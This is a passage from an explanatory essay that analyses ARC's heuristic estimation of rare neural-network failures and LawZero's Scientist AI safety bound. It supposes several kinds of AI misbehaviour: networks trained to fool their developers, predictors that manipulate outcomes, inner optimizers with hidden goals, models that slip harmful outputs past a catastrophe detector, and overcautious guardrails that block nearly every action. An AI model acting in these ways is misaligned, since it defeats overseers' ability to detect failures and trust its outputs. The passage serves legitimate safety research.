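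Its main example is twin primes, which are primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Near one million, about one number in 13.8 is prime. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, about one number in 191 would start a twin pair. But the two are related. If x is a prime above 2, then x + 2 is odd, which doubles its chance of being prime and raises the estimate to one in 95. If x is a prime above 3, then x isn't a multiple of 3, which makes x + 2 more likely to be a multiple of 3 and lowers the estimate to one in 127. Similar corrections for 5, 7 and all larger primes bring the estimate to about one in 145, and the resulting formula agrees well with actual counts.

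The first correction made the estimate worse, since one in 191 was closer to the final figure than one in 95, even though the argument about odd numbers is valid. Christiano and colleagues accept that even a very good method will sometimes become less accurate when it takes a valid argument into account.

An overlooked relation can also cause much larger errors. The same reasoning applied to x and x + 1 predicts, with probability 1, that infinitely many such pairs are both prime. But one of the two numbers is always even, so the only prime pair is 2 and 3. The probability of 1 was calculated by assuming the events were independent, and it didn't account for the possibility that they weren't. Likewise, a δ calculated inside a heuristic argument doesn't account for the possibility that the argument's assumptions are false.

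*Competing with sampling* gives an example closer to catastrophe detection. Suppose the detector outputs 1 only when three conditions all hold, and each holds on one input in a million. If an analysis of the model shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is (10^−6)^3 = 10^−18. Observing such an event directly would take about 10^18 samples. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about 3 million samples, or perhaps a hundred times as many for a precise estimate, because each condition holds only about once in a million samples.

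If the three conditions always occur together, the true probability is 10^−6, a trillion times the estimate of 10^−18. The samples would probably reveal this overlap, because any input that met one condition would meet all three. A partial overlap is harder to detect. If one in a thousand inputs that meet the first condition also meets the other two, the probability is 10^−9, still a billion times the estimate, but three million samples would contain an average of only 0.003 such inputs. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on the argument for independence, which is a version of the earlier premise that errors aren't coordinated.

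### What a heuristic estimator should do

A proof checker is a program that takes a statement and a supposed proof and determines whether the proof is valid. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano et al., 2024) defines a *heuristic estimator* by analogy. The estimator takes a formal expression Y for some number and a set of arguments π, and returns a best guess, written G(Y | π). It always returns a number, even if π is empty, whereas a proof checker gives no verdict on the statement until it receives a valid proof.

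Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a good estimator should have:

- The estimate of a known constant is that constant.
- The estimate of a sum is the sum of the estimates, and similarly for multiples.
- If someone supplies a proof that Y is at least 0, the estimate is at least 0.
- Irrelevant arguments make no difference.
- Repeating or reordering the arguments makes no difference.
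- If no argument in π relates X to Y, then G(XY | π) = G(X | π) · G(Y | π).

They knew of no estimator with all six properties, and some natural candidates fail on simple examples. One candidate is the midpoint between the highest proven lower bound and the lowest proven upper bound. Let A and B each be 0 or 1, with definitions so complicated that nobody can prove anything more about them. Exactly one of the products AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) equals 1, so they add up to 1. The midpoint for each product is ½, so the four estimates add up to 2.

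*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations* adds the requirement that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. In the simplest version, G(Y − G(Y | π) | π) = 0, where G(Y | π) is the estimate of Y given the arguments π. If the same arguments implied that the estimate was 5 too low, the estimator should already have added 5. It is hard to check whether a particular estimator meets the stronger versions of this requirement, so the paper also considers *accuracy*, which roughly means that the errors average out to zero over a given distribution of expressions. But the paper found barriers to building an accurate estimator even for two fairly simple problems.

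ARC has since adopted a more concrete target. A new method should estimate a network's average output at least as accurately as running the network on random inputs, using the same amount of computation. Researchers can test by experiment whether a method meets this target, and for some kinds of network they can prove that it does.

### Estimating without extrapolating

ARC wants the estimates to be *mechanistic*, meaning that they follow from the network's structure. Suppose a network takes 30 bits as input and outputs 0 or 1. A simple heuristic argument gives an estimate of 0 for its average output, but the network outputs 1 on the first hundred inputs that anyone tries. Sampling then gives an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator with no further argument returns 100/2^30, or about one in ten million, because it counts the hundred known outputs and keeps the default of 0 for the rest.

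If the hundred inputs were random draws, the held-out bound would give 95% confidence that the network outputs 1 on at least 97% of all inputs. ARC deliberately ignores this evidence, even though doing so is poor statistics. Training selects a network for looking good on the inputs that its developers check, so ARC doesn't want the estimate to assume that the network behaves the same way on other inputs. If the network does output 1 everywhere, ARC expects that a short explanation exists, and an estimator given that explanation can return 1.

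The rule also applies to parts of the network. A correlation between two neurons on a hundred samples isn't enough reason to presume they are correlated in general. A mechanistic method may examine randomly chosen inputs or components, as long as it doesn't treat them as representative.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Its working test, which it admits isn't entirely correct, is whether a method avoids random sampling. ARC says its researchers still agree well enough on particular cases to guide their work.

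### The matching sampling principle

ARC's central conjecture is the *matching sampling principle*. An early version was that every network has a short explanation from which an estimator can calculate the network's average output. This was too easy to satisfy, because the "explanation" could just be the answer. The current version divides the input into a context c and a remainder x. It requires good estimates for randomly chosen contexts, and a short explanation can't list the answers for all of them.

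The principle states that for every architecture M there is an estimator G, and for every setting θ of the weights there is an explanation π whose length is at most a fixed multiple of the length of θ. For every number of samples N, three conditions hold:

1. G takes at most a fixed multiple of the time needed to run the network on N inputs.
2. The squared error of G, averaged over contexts, is no larger than that of sampling:

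   E_c[(G(θ, π, c, N) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ (1/N) · E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))].

3. G is mechanistic.

The right-hand side of the second condition is the average squared error of an estimate made by running the network on N random inputs. ARC writes ε² for 1/N, but this ε is a tolerance for the estimate, not the error limit of a PAC guarantee. Random sampling meets the first two conditions on average, so the substance of the conditions depends mostly on what the undefined word in the third means.

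We can derive a δ from the error condition, although it doesn't contain one. If the output is 0 or 1, its variance is at most ¼, so with N = 10,000 the average squared error is at most 0.000025. At most 1% of contexts can have a squared error at least a hundred times that large, so the estimate is within 0.05 of the truth for at least 99% of contexts. This 1% is a share of contexts, whereas δ in a PAC theorem is a share of training samples. The difference matters when an estimate is wrong, because repeating a random-sampling estimate with new inputs can correct it, but a deterministic estimator returns the same wrong number for that context every time.

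The principle also guarantees very little about rare events. If a catastrophe has probability p, the variance is about p, and an estimate of zero has squared error p². This meets the error condition whenever p is below about 1/N, so an estimator could match sampling and still return zero for every catastrophe too rare to appear in the sample. ARC hopes for more because trained networks have a lot of structure, and it expects a method that matches sampling on every network to do far better on highly structured ones.

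The reason to believe the principle is the *no-coincidence principle*, which holds that when a mathematical object behaves in a way that a simple heuristic argument makes very unlikely, there is some structural reason. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, and the heuristic estimate was 50%. A gap of one percentage point would essentially never occur over 2^100 independent coin flips. One possible reason for the gap is that several parts of the circuit reuse the same inputs, which the explanation can include. Another is that only ten of the input bits matter, so the output depends on just 1,024 cases, and chance alone could easily produce 49%. The explanation can then identify the ten bits, and the estimator can check the 1,024 cases itself. These examples make the principle plausible, but ARC has no proof that every discrepancy has a reason of this kind.

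### Cumulant propagation

ARC's best-developed method follows a distribution of inputs through a network, one layer at a time. It applies to *multilayer perceptrons*, simple networks in which each neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and then applies a fixed function to it. This function is usually ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

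The method summarizes each layer's distribution by its *cumulants*. The first-order cumulants are the means of the neurons, and the second-order ones are their variances and covariances. Cumulants of third order and higher are all zero for a normal distribution, so they measure how far the layer's distribution departs from a normal one. An order-K version of the method tracks cumulants up to order K.

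With K = 2, it works like this:

1. The inputs are independent standard normal numbers, so every mean is 0, every variance is 1 and every covariance is 0.
2. A layer's weight matrix W turns the means μ into Wμ and the covariance matrix Σ into WΣWᵀ. This step is exact.
3. The method treats the weighted sums as normally distributed and calculates the mean and variance of each neuron's output. For a sum with mean 0 and variance 1, the ReLU output has a mean of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341.
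4. It multiplies the covariance of each pair of neurons by the average slope of ReLU at each of them. The slope is 1 for positive sums and 0 for negative ones, so it averages ½ here. A covariance of 0.1 becomes 0.1 × ½ × ½ = 0.025. The exact value for two normal sums is 0.0258.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for each later layer, and the means at the last layer are the estimate.

In the first hidden layer, the sums are normal. In later layers they are only close to normal, because each one adds up many ReLU outputs that are not normal. The heuristic step is to ignore whatever the cumulants up to order K leave out. Raising K improves the estimate in wide networks, but a full list of order-K cumulants has n^K entries for a layer of n neurons.

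### Results for wide random networks

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) proved in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* that a refined version of this method beats sampling for networks with a fixed number of layers. The theorem assumes that the weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with variance 2/n, as they often are before training starts. It also assumes polynomial activation functions instead of ReLU.

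For a network of width n, sampling N inputs takes time proportional to n²N and gives a mean squared error proportional to 1/N. Basic cumulant propagation achieves the same error in the same time, up to constant factors. A factorized version, which stores the higher cumulants in a compact form, takes time proportional to only nN when N is at least on the order of n², so it is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to n.

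The estimator receives one particular network and estimates that network's average output. However, the theorem averages the squared error over random draws of the *weights*, so it permits large errors on a small share of networks. It also applies in the limit of large n and leaves its constants unspecified, so it gives no error figure for a network of any particular width.

Wu and colleagues ran experiments on ReLU networks up to 256 neurons wide, with 2 to 12 hidden layers. They computed reference values by running about 17 billion random inputs through each network. At width 256, and with the same number of arithmetic operations, the factorized versions had a mean squared error around 1,000 times smaller than sampling for networks with 2 hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times smaller for networks with 4. With 8 hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4. The method also did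 badly on narrow networks, where a higher K could make the estimate worse.

These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) reports that the method often takes longer to run than sampling, because the center made no serious attempt to optimize the code.

Unlike sampling error, this error grows with depth. Wu and colleagues conjecture that, relative to the variance of the output, this error is at most a constant times (L/n)^K for L hidden layers. Their measurements roughly fit this formula, but they have not proved it.

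They also tested rare events. In networks of width 256, they replaced the last ReLU with a function that outputs 1 if the weighted sum is above 3 and 0 otherwise, so that the average output is a small probability. The method used about as much computation as running the network on 5,695 samples. Sampling with that many inputs is nearly useless for probabilities much below one in 5,700. For probabilities around two in a million, a hundred times lower, the method's relative error was below 30%. Sampling would need about 6 million inputs to do as well. The method outperformed every alternative they tried until the probability was nearly 10,000 times smaller than one in 5,700.

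This is the best evidence that reasoning from weights can find failures that no practical test would. But the "failure" was an unusually large number in a random network, and the network had not been selected to hide it. ARC has also found mechanistic methods that compete with sampling on a few other problems, such as estimating the volume of the region where random half-spaces overlap, but the instances of those problems are also random.

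### Rare outputs of small language models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, had already tested estimation methods on trained transformers with one, two and four layers. The task was to estimate how often a particular token would be the model's top choice when the input was random text, such as hexadecimal characters or English words. They chose tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion and allowed each method 65,536 runs of the model, so few that ordinary sampling would almost always find nothing. They measured the true probabilities with 4.3 billion runs, although even this produces only about four occurrences of a one-in-a-billion token.

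Two of the methods use *importance sampling*, which draws inputs from an altered distribution that makes the rare output more common, then corrects for the change. If an input is a thousand times as likely under the altered distribution, each occurrence counts as one thousandth. One method alters the probability of each input token separately. The other changes an input one token at a time, favoring changes that bring the model closer to the target output.

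Their other approach, *activation extrapolation*, fits a distribution to the model's internal activity and calculates how often that distribution would produce a given output. The main version splits the activity just before the output into two uncorrelated parts and assumes they are independent. It can then combine the first part from any run with the second part from any other, which turns 65,536 real samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones.

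Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling was generally the better of the two. Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p with the loss p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. This loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. Before scoring, they adjusted each method's outputs with a fitted formula, partly because many of the raw estimates were zero. Fitting the formula requires events whose true probability is known, and such events may not exist for real catastrophes.

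Wu and Hilton remain interested in activation extrapolation despite its worse results, because importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the rare output. If a model fails only on inputs that nobody can find, importance sampling will probably return zero. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) also relies on search. It breaks the rare event into stages, each closer to the target output, and multiplies the probabilities of reaching each stage from the one before. Six stages with a probability of one in ten each give one in a million. The stages don't have to be independent, because each probability is conditional on the earlier stages.

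### A public contest

In May 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the contest platform AIcrowd opened a competition to estimate the average outputs of random ReLU networks from their weights. Entrants could use any method, including sampling, and AIcrowd ranked entries mainly by mean squared error within a fixed budget of arithmetic operations. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, ARC strongly expected the best possible methods to be mechanistic, but admitted that its own methods break down as depth grows.

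The main competition's first phase used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, with a budget equivalent to running each network on about 65,000 inputs. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. In *Variance reduction beats closure refinement*, one entrant describes starting with a method that tracked the full covariance matrix. Three attempts to improve it failed to beat a simple example the organizers had supplied. The entrant then switched to a sampler that uses balanced sets of inputs to cancel part of the random error, and scored 23 times better.

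This is unsurprising given the conjectured error formula. The ratio of depth to width was 32/256, or 1/8, compared with 1/64 in the successful experiments with four hidden layers. For K = 3, this eightfold increase multiplies the error limit by 512. For the second phase, which closed in October, the organizers made the networks 1,024 wide and 16 deep, which restored the ratio to 1/64. They said the change was meant to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive.

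In the first phase, skilled entrants competing for prizes found sampling easier to improve than the mechanistic methods then available, even for purely random networks. This doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, which claims only that a good mechanistic estimator exists.

### From random networks to trained ones

Cumulant propagation works on random networks because their higher-order cumulants are small enough to ignore. Training can make particular higher-order cumulants important, and the method cannot identify which ones. ARC plans to supply this information as *advice*, an explanation built up during training with an update after each step. Its researchers have made partial progress on networks with a single, very wide hidden layer, where training changes only the second set of weights.

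Under the matching sampling principle, an explanation only has to exist. ARC therefore has a second version, "train and explain", in which an algorithm produces the explanation alongside training, using the same random choices and taking at most a fixed multiple of the training time. The error is then also averaged over training runs. If explaining takes as long as training, the total computation doubles, which ARC considers a small burden for avoiding catastrophe. This version doesn't require any way of verifying the explanation, so the estimator would have to use the explanation unchecked.

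Cryptography gives a strong reason to watch training instead of inspecting the finished network. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to *obfuscate* a program, which roughly means scrambling it so thoroughly that reading the code is no more useful than running it. If a network's weights could hide an algorithm this way, no efficient inspection would uncover it. The principle could still be true, because the unscrambled program might serve as the explanation, but nobody could find that explanation from the weights alone. ARC proposes recording each structure as training creates it, though this wouldn't help anyone who receives a finished network without its training history.

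ARC doesn't yet know how to carry out this plan. In an account of its research, ARC says it doesn't fully understand any non-trivial problem in which an estimator has to identify and use structure, and that continued failure on toy examples would be a serious warning sign.

Estimation is also harder for real inputs, because users' questions don't follow a normal distribution or any other known formula. ARC is willing to learn the input distribution from samples, arguing that training may have shaped the network to fool its developers but no similar process has shaped nature. This argument is reasonable for photographs of the weather but less convincing for messages from people trying to make the system misbehave. The catastrophe detector, C, can also fail. If a capable model finds harmful outputs that C marks as safe, even a perfect estimate of how often C outputs 1 will be lower than the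 true rate of harmful outputs.

### Surprise accounting

An estimate can be right by luck, or because its author adjusted the explanation until the number fitted. *Surprise accounting* is ARC's test of whether an explanation is complete. It adds the surprise in whatever the explanation had to calculate or check to the surprise that remains in the network's actual performance, given the resulting estimate. Surprise is measured in bits, and an event with probability 1/2^k counts as k bits. In *AlgZoo*, Hilton (2026) calls a network fully understood if the total is no more than the number of bits of optimization used to select the network.

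Suppose someone tries 1,024 random networks and keeps the best, which answers 20 yes-or-no questions correctly. Choosing the best of 1,024 amounts to 10 bits of optimization, but 20 correct guesses have 20 bits of surprise, so 10 bits remain unexplained. An analyst then finds a coincidence in the weights, with a probability of 1/16, and shows that it makes the network answer the other fifteen questions correctly if it answers a certain five correctly. The coincidence has 4 bits of surprise and the five correct answers have 5, for a total of 9, which the selection fully accounts for. A false explanation would not help, because an estimate based on it would leave the network's real performance as surprising as before.

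An explanation can pass this test for average performance and still give a poor estimate for rare failures. A flaw that affects one input in a billion barely changes the average, so an explanation can omit the flaw yet account for the average almost perfectly. Rare failures therefore need a separate estimate.

Even explaining average performance is hard for tiny trained networks. Hilton's *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters that perform simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The largest one that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. The next one its researchers studied substantially has 432 parameters and reads lists of ten numbers, and they have so far failed to understand it. Hilton would regard a mechanistic estimate that matched sampling on this network as a major research breakthrough,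 though he considers that easier than full understanding.

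## A worked case: the safety argument for the Scientist AI predictor

ARC hopes to calculate how often a finished network will fail. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, which the nonprofit LawZero released on July 2, 2026, argues that a particular way of training networks would almost never produce a dangerous one. The paper, by a team led by the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, is about a proposed system called Scientist AI. In its press release, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero calls the chance of training a dangerous system "extremely small" under stated conditions, but adds that the case rests on assumptions and isn't an absolute guarantee.

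The claim is structured like a PAC guarantee, with δ as a share of training runs and a limit on added risk in place of ε. But the paper gives no value for either, so by the definition used here, the claim is only a template for a heuristic guarantee.

### The predictor and its target

The predictor, Q, takes a statement y and some context x and returns a probability, Q(y | x), that y is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a 0.05 probability that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030.

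An ordinary language model learns what people are likely to write next, and people often write false things. Scientist AI's developers would therefore sort the training text into two kinds of record. Measurements, the outputs of executed programs and proven theorems count as facts. Everything else becomes a "communication act", which records only that a certain source said something. If the Flat Earth Society's website claims that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward, the record is only that the website made this claim. Whether the claim is true is an unobserved variable, and Q has to assign it a probability as part of explaining why the website made it. Users can then ask Q what is true instead of what a person would say.

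The training target is a *Bayesian posterior*, written P_n. Its calculation starts with a *prior*, which gives every theory of the world a weight before any data arrive and favors theories with short descriptions. Bayes' rule then multiplies each weight by the probability that the theory gave to the n observations, and rescales the weights to sum to 1. P_n(y | x) is the weighted average of the theories' predictions. The training loss, J(Q), is zero only if Q agrees with P_n on every query.

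Bengio's team calls P_n honest because it depends only on the prior and the data, and no aim influences its output. P_n can still be wrong if the data are misleading.

### What an exact posterior would guarantee

An earlier paper, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024), worked out what such a posterior could guarantee if someone could compute it exactly. Suppose one of several theories is correct, but nobody knows which, and each gives an estimate of the risk of an action. The average of these estimates may be below the true risk if the incorrect theories give low estimates. The highest estimate can't be, because the correct theory's estimate is among them.

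Since some theories are much less plausible than others, the method leaves out the least plausible ones. It ranks theories by posterior weight and keeps a theory if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those above it. Here is an invented example:

| Theory | Posterior weight | Weight ÷ running total | Predicted chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1% |
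| B | 0.25 | 0.26 | 3% |
| C | 0.04 | 0.04 | 40% |
| D | 0.01 | 0.01 | 90% |

With α = 0.02, the method keeps A, B and C and estimates the risk at 40%. With α = 0.05, it keeps only A and B and estimates 3%. The weighted average of all four theories' risk estimates is about 4%.

Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true risk never exceeds this estimate, at any time or in any context. The data don't have to be i.i.d. The proof tracks 1/(posterior weight of the true theory), which never rises on average when the data come from that theory. They compare it to the price of a stock. If the price had more than a δ chance of ever growing by a factor of 1/δ, someone could profit on average by buying at the start and selling at that point, which is impossible if the price never rises on average. So with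 probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's weight never falls below δ times its prior weight, which is more than α, and the method always keeps the true theory.

This is a formal guarantee, and its δ is a probability over the draw of the data. One of its premises is that the true theory is on the list. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio defends this premise by allowing theories to be computer programs of any length. He is confident that such a list includes a correct explanation, or at least the best one a human could conceive.

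But a longer list of theories makes the method more cautious. If the true theory takes 1,000 bits to describe, its prior weight is about 2^−1000, and a δ of 0.01 requires an α below about 10^−303. The method then has to consider theories that the data have almost ruled out, and some of those may predict harm from almost any action. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem. They also have a version for i.i.d. data that needs only one cautious theory, but it holds only after "enough" data, and they don't say how much is enough.

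The experiment shows the same trade-off. An agent repeatedly chose among ten actions whose rewards depended on a hidden string of ten bits, and any reward above a threshold caused an explosion. There are only 1,024 such strings, so the posterior was easy to compute exactly. Over 10,000 episodes, a very small α prevented most explosions by blocking almost every action, while an α near 1 blocked very little and explosions were frequent. Values in between did about as well as averaging over the theories. Each string had a prior weight of 1/1,024, so even a δ of 5% requires an α below 0.00005, which is in the overcautious range. With a large α, the method usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

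The guarantee also needs exact posteriors, which nobody can compute for a realistic set of theories. Bengio notes that better approximations need more computing power but not more data. However, a neural network that approximates the posterior may leave out a plausible theory. Bengio considers this the more serious danger, because the network gives the missing theory almost no probability, so drawing theories from the network won't reveal the gap. He suggests making sure the network at least considers every theory in the scientific literature, so that it would miss only what humans also miss.

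The 2026 paper still assumes that some theory on the list is correct, but it examines what can go wrong when Q is only close to P_n.

### Accuracy: how often Q is overconfident

The accuracy argument concerns one kind of mistake, which is being confident when the data don't justify it. For a number ρ between 0 and 1, Q fails on a query if either

- Q(y | x) > 1 − ρ/2 while P_n(y | x) < 1 − ρ, or
- Q(y | x) < ρ/2 while P_n(y | x) > ρ.

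With ρ = 0.1, Q fails if it outputs "more than 95%" when the posterior is below 90%, or "less than 5%" when the posterior is above 10%. Let λ_n be the distribution of queries that Q receives in use. Q has *(ρ, ε)-epistemic caution* if the probability that it fails on a query drawn from λ_n is at most ε.

This closely resembles the error limit in a PAC guarantee. One difference is that it measures mistakes against the posterior P_n instead of the truth. If P_n is 99% sure of something false, Q can repeat the mistake without failing.

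A PAC theorem would go on to give the number of examples or training steps that achieves a given ε. Here the argument relies on the paper's Assumption 4.13. It states that there are tolerances δ₁, δ₂, … shrinking to zero such that, as training continues,

λ_n(|Q_t − P_n| > δ_t) → 0,

where Q_t is the predictor after t steps. (These tolerances have nothing to do with the δ of a PAC guarantee.) In words, Q gets close to the posterior on nearly all the queries it will meet in use.

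Proposition 4.14 concludes that failures become vanishingly rare. The proof takes two steps:

1. On any query where Q fails, Q and P_n differ by more than ρ/2. With ρ = 0.1, for example, one is above 95% and the other below 90%.
2. At some point δ_t drops below ρ/2. From then on, every failure is a query on which Q and P_n differ by more than δ_t, and by the assumption the probability of such queries goes to zero.

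The proof is correct, but it assumes nearly all of what it concludes, because its premise is that the learned predictor is close to P_n on the queries it receives in use. In Valiant's model, low error on new cases follows from fitting enough examples from the same distribution. The argument here assumes away both the difficulty of training and any distribution shift. J is zero only at P_n, but this doesn't help much because a training method may never reach that minimum.

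The assumption also gives no rate of convergence. Suppose the share of queries on which Q is too far from P_n after t steps is 1/log₁₀ t. This share goes to zero, as the assumption requires, but it is still about 8% after a trillion steps, and reaching 1% takes 10^100 steps. Bengio's team describes its accuracy claims as asymptotic and leaves the size of the remaining error to future work.

Even a good rate would limit only the average error, so the predictor could still make large errors on rare queries. For safety-critical questions, the paper therefore recommends using wide safety margins and refusing to answer when uncertainty is large.

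### The guardrail and the meaning of "dangerous"

Before the system releases a prediction, a *guardrail* uses Q to estimate how much the release would increase the chance of some harmful event H, compared with giving no answer. LawZero gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. Q puts the chance of success at 55%. The guardrail then estimates a 30% chance that releasing this number would lead to harm, so it withholds the prediction.

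The paper measures the increase in *log-odds*, ln(p/(1 − p)). For rare events, adding 0.69 to the log-odds roughly doubles the probability, whether it starts at one in a thousand or one in a million. The guardrail blocks any release that would raise the log-odds by at least α, which is a different α from the one in the earlier paper.

A predictor is *dangerous* if, with its guardrail on, answering queries over the whole period of use would raise the log-odds of H by more than a limit, A_safe. This increase is calculated using the exact posterior P_n, so if P_n underestimates some hazard, a predictor that causes real harm through it may not count as dangerous. Bengio's team says that its theorems don't settle whether P_n recognizes the relevant hazards.

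The paper also has to assume that the guardrail would be safe enough if it used P_n itself. Checking each release isn't enough to show this. If a thousand releases each added 0.01 to the log-odds and the effects added up, the log-odds would rise by 10, which would multiply a small probability by about 22,000.

### Training without regard to consequences

A predictor could also become accurate by changing the world. LawZero compares this to a Brazil player who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then plays badly on purpose. To remove this incentive, the paper requires *consequence-invariant* training, in which nothing rewards, penalizes or selects a predictor based on what happens when people use its answers. Developers may train Q to forecast the effects of its own answers, but they may not choose between two versions of Q by checking which made fewer mistakes after release.

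The requirement also has a mathematical version. Roughly, if two futures are equally probable under the prior and the past doesn't distinguish them, swapping them throughout should not affect the training process. Bengio's team proves that P_n has the corresponding symmetry.

In one of the paper's examples, a counter starts at zero and moves up or down by one at each step. The predictor's output, which is between ¼ and ¾, sets the chance of moving up. A symmetric predictor can't steer the counter toward 5 from every starting point, because it would have to steer equally strongly toward −5. But it could steer the counter toward 0, which stays the same when up and down are swapped. The paper acknowledges that the symmetry therefore gives no protection against goals that the swap leaves unchanged.

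### The safety bound

The main theorem sorts predictors into narrow *loss bands*, each containing predictors with nearly the same training loss. It uses two quantities:

- **R_shell** is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any loss band when the network's weights are random, before training.
- **C_bad** is a limit on how much training can multiply that share. If one in a billion random networks in a band is dangerous and C_bad is 1,000, then at most one in a million trained networks in that band is dangerous.

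Theorem 5.26 states that, at every step of training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

For the proof, let B stand for a loss band and take probabilities over training runs. Then

P(dangerous) = Σ P(dangerous | B) · P(B) ≤ Σ C_bad · R_shell · P(B) = C_bad · R_shell.

The first step splits the runs by loss band. The second uses the definitions of the two quantities, and the last uses the fact that the probabilities of the bands sum to 1. This proves only that an average can't exceed an upper limit on its terms.

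The bound is useful only if the product of R_shell and C_bad is small. If R_shell is 10^−9 and C_bad is 10^3, at most one training run in a million produces a dangerous predictor. If C_bad is 10^9, the product is 1 and the bound is vacuous. The theorem requires only that C_bad be finite, which is nearly automatic if there are finitely many bands and, as the paper assumes, training can't produce anything that had no chance of arising at random. C_bad can then be one divided by the smallest nonzero share of dangerous predictors in any band. The safety case therefore depends on dangerous predictors being extremely rare in every loss band and on training not making them much more common. The paper argues for both claims but doesn't prove them.

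### Why dangerous predictors might be rare

The paper argues that harmful predictors are rare because serious harm would take many mistakes that fit together. In its example, Q is the guardrail of a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms 100 users over 100 critical turns each. Q would have to wrongly approve all 10,000 turns. If 1% of predictors in a loss band make any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the share that makes all of them is 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

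Bengio's team calls the 1% illustrative and notes that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the tiny share of dangerous predictors in the example comes entirely from assuming independence. A predictor that doesn't understand emotional dependence might approve all 10,000 turns because of that single flaw. If one predictor in a million has the flaw, at least one in a million is dangerous, however many turns the harm requires. The argument also helps little against a harm that takes only one wrong answer, since the share of dangerous predictors could then be the full 1%. The paper covers only harms that need many deviations from P_n or very large ones.

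An appendix replaces the independence calculation with a geometric one, which treats Q's errors as a vector in a space with roughly one dimension per possible query. If every direction is equally likely, the errors rarely concentrate on the few queries that matter for a particular harm. For example, if 10,000 of a million dimensions matter, they account for 1% of the squared error on average. By the appendix's formula, the probability that they account for 2% or more is below e^−1,957, or about 10^−850.

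The result is very sensitive to the number of dimensions. If errors have common causes, so that only 100 directions are independent and one of them matters, the same formula gives a limit of 0.82. According to the appendix, the rarity can disappear if harmful errors line up with directions in which the loss barely changes.

The paper also adds correction terms to the exponent for the number of different harmful patterns and for the effects of training. According to the paper, these should grow with the number of dimensions that matter, which is 10,000 in this example. A correction of 2,000 would be enough to cancel the exponent of 1,957. If a dangerous predictor needed 10% of its error on the critical queries instead of 2%, the exponent would be about 72,000, and only a much larger correction could cancel it. The paper doesn't estimate this percentage for any real harm.

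Bengio (2025) had argued similarly, in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, that predictors with goals of their own fill an exponentially small part of the space of possible predictors. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he described the guarantee as protection against anything a randomly initialized network couldn't do without incredible luck. This reasoning is convincing for high-loss bands, which contain almost all random networks, because those networks are incompetent. But R_shell also covers low-loss bands, where training is supposed to end up. A random network with a very low loss would be about as good a forecaster as a trained one, so its safety can't come from incompetence.

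### Why training might not favor them

Consequence-invariance is the main reason to expect a small C_bad. If nothing in training rewards the harm, training can favor dangerous predictors only by accident, for example because they have unusually large or small gradients. The training objective also discourages coordinated mistakes, because it penalizes any departure from P_n.

This is a good reason to expect less enrichment than reinforcement learning might produce, but it doesn't establish how much remains. Training can change how common a property is without rewarding it. For example, Pakman and colleagues' trained networks beat typical ones on new images, although nothing in training rewarded that. That shift was beneficial, but relying on a bound with an R_shell of 10^−9 requires a reason to believe that no bad shift is as large as a factor of a billion.

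The penalty for departing from P_n also has limits, because J is an average over queries. If safety questions make up 1% of the weight in J, the overall loss can be 0.0001 even when the loss on those questions is 0.01.

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the mathematical guarantee also requires training from scratch, so fine-tuning an existing language model would lose it. An existing model has already learned to imitate people, so the argument can no longer rely on dangerous behavior being rare in random networks. LawZero's early plans still include such fine-tuning because it is much cheaper. Bengio thinks the result will probably be fine anyway, but that is an empirical claim that the theorem does not support.

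The paper offers a simpler fallback for readers who reject the claim about C_bad. If Q converges to P_n, and P_n's own guardrail is safe enough, the system becomes safe in the limit. This argument avoids C_bad and R_shell, but it again assumes convergence without giving a rate.

### Objections and replies

Some critics doubt that a system can model the world well without something like goals. They argue that a powerful predictor will form hypotheses about itself, and that any differences between its world model and reality could act like persistent goals. A related worry is that training might produce an *inner optimizer*, a part of the network that pursues its own ends while giving plausible explanations. Bengio's team replies that, to be dangerous, mistakes have to form a coordinated pattern of departures from P_n, whether they come from an inner optimizer or ordinary error, and that such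 patterns are rare. This reply makes the argument more general, but the argument then depends entirely on the estimates of R_shell and C_bad.

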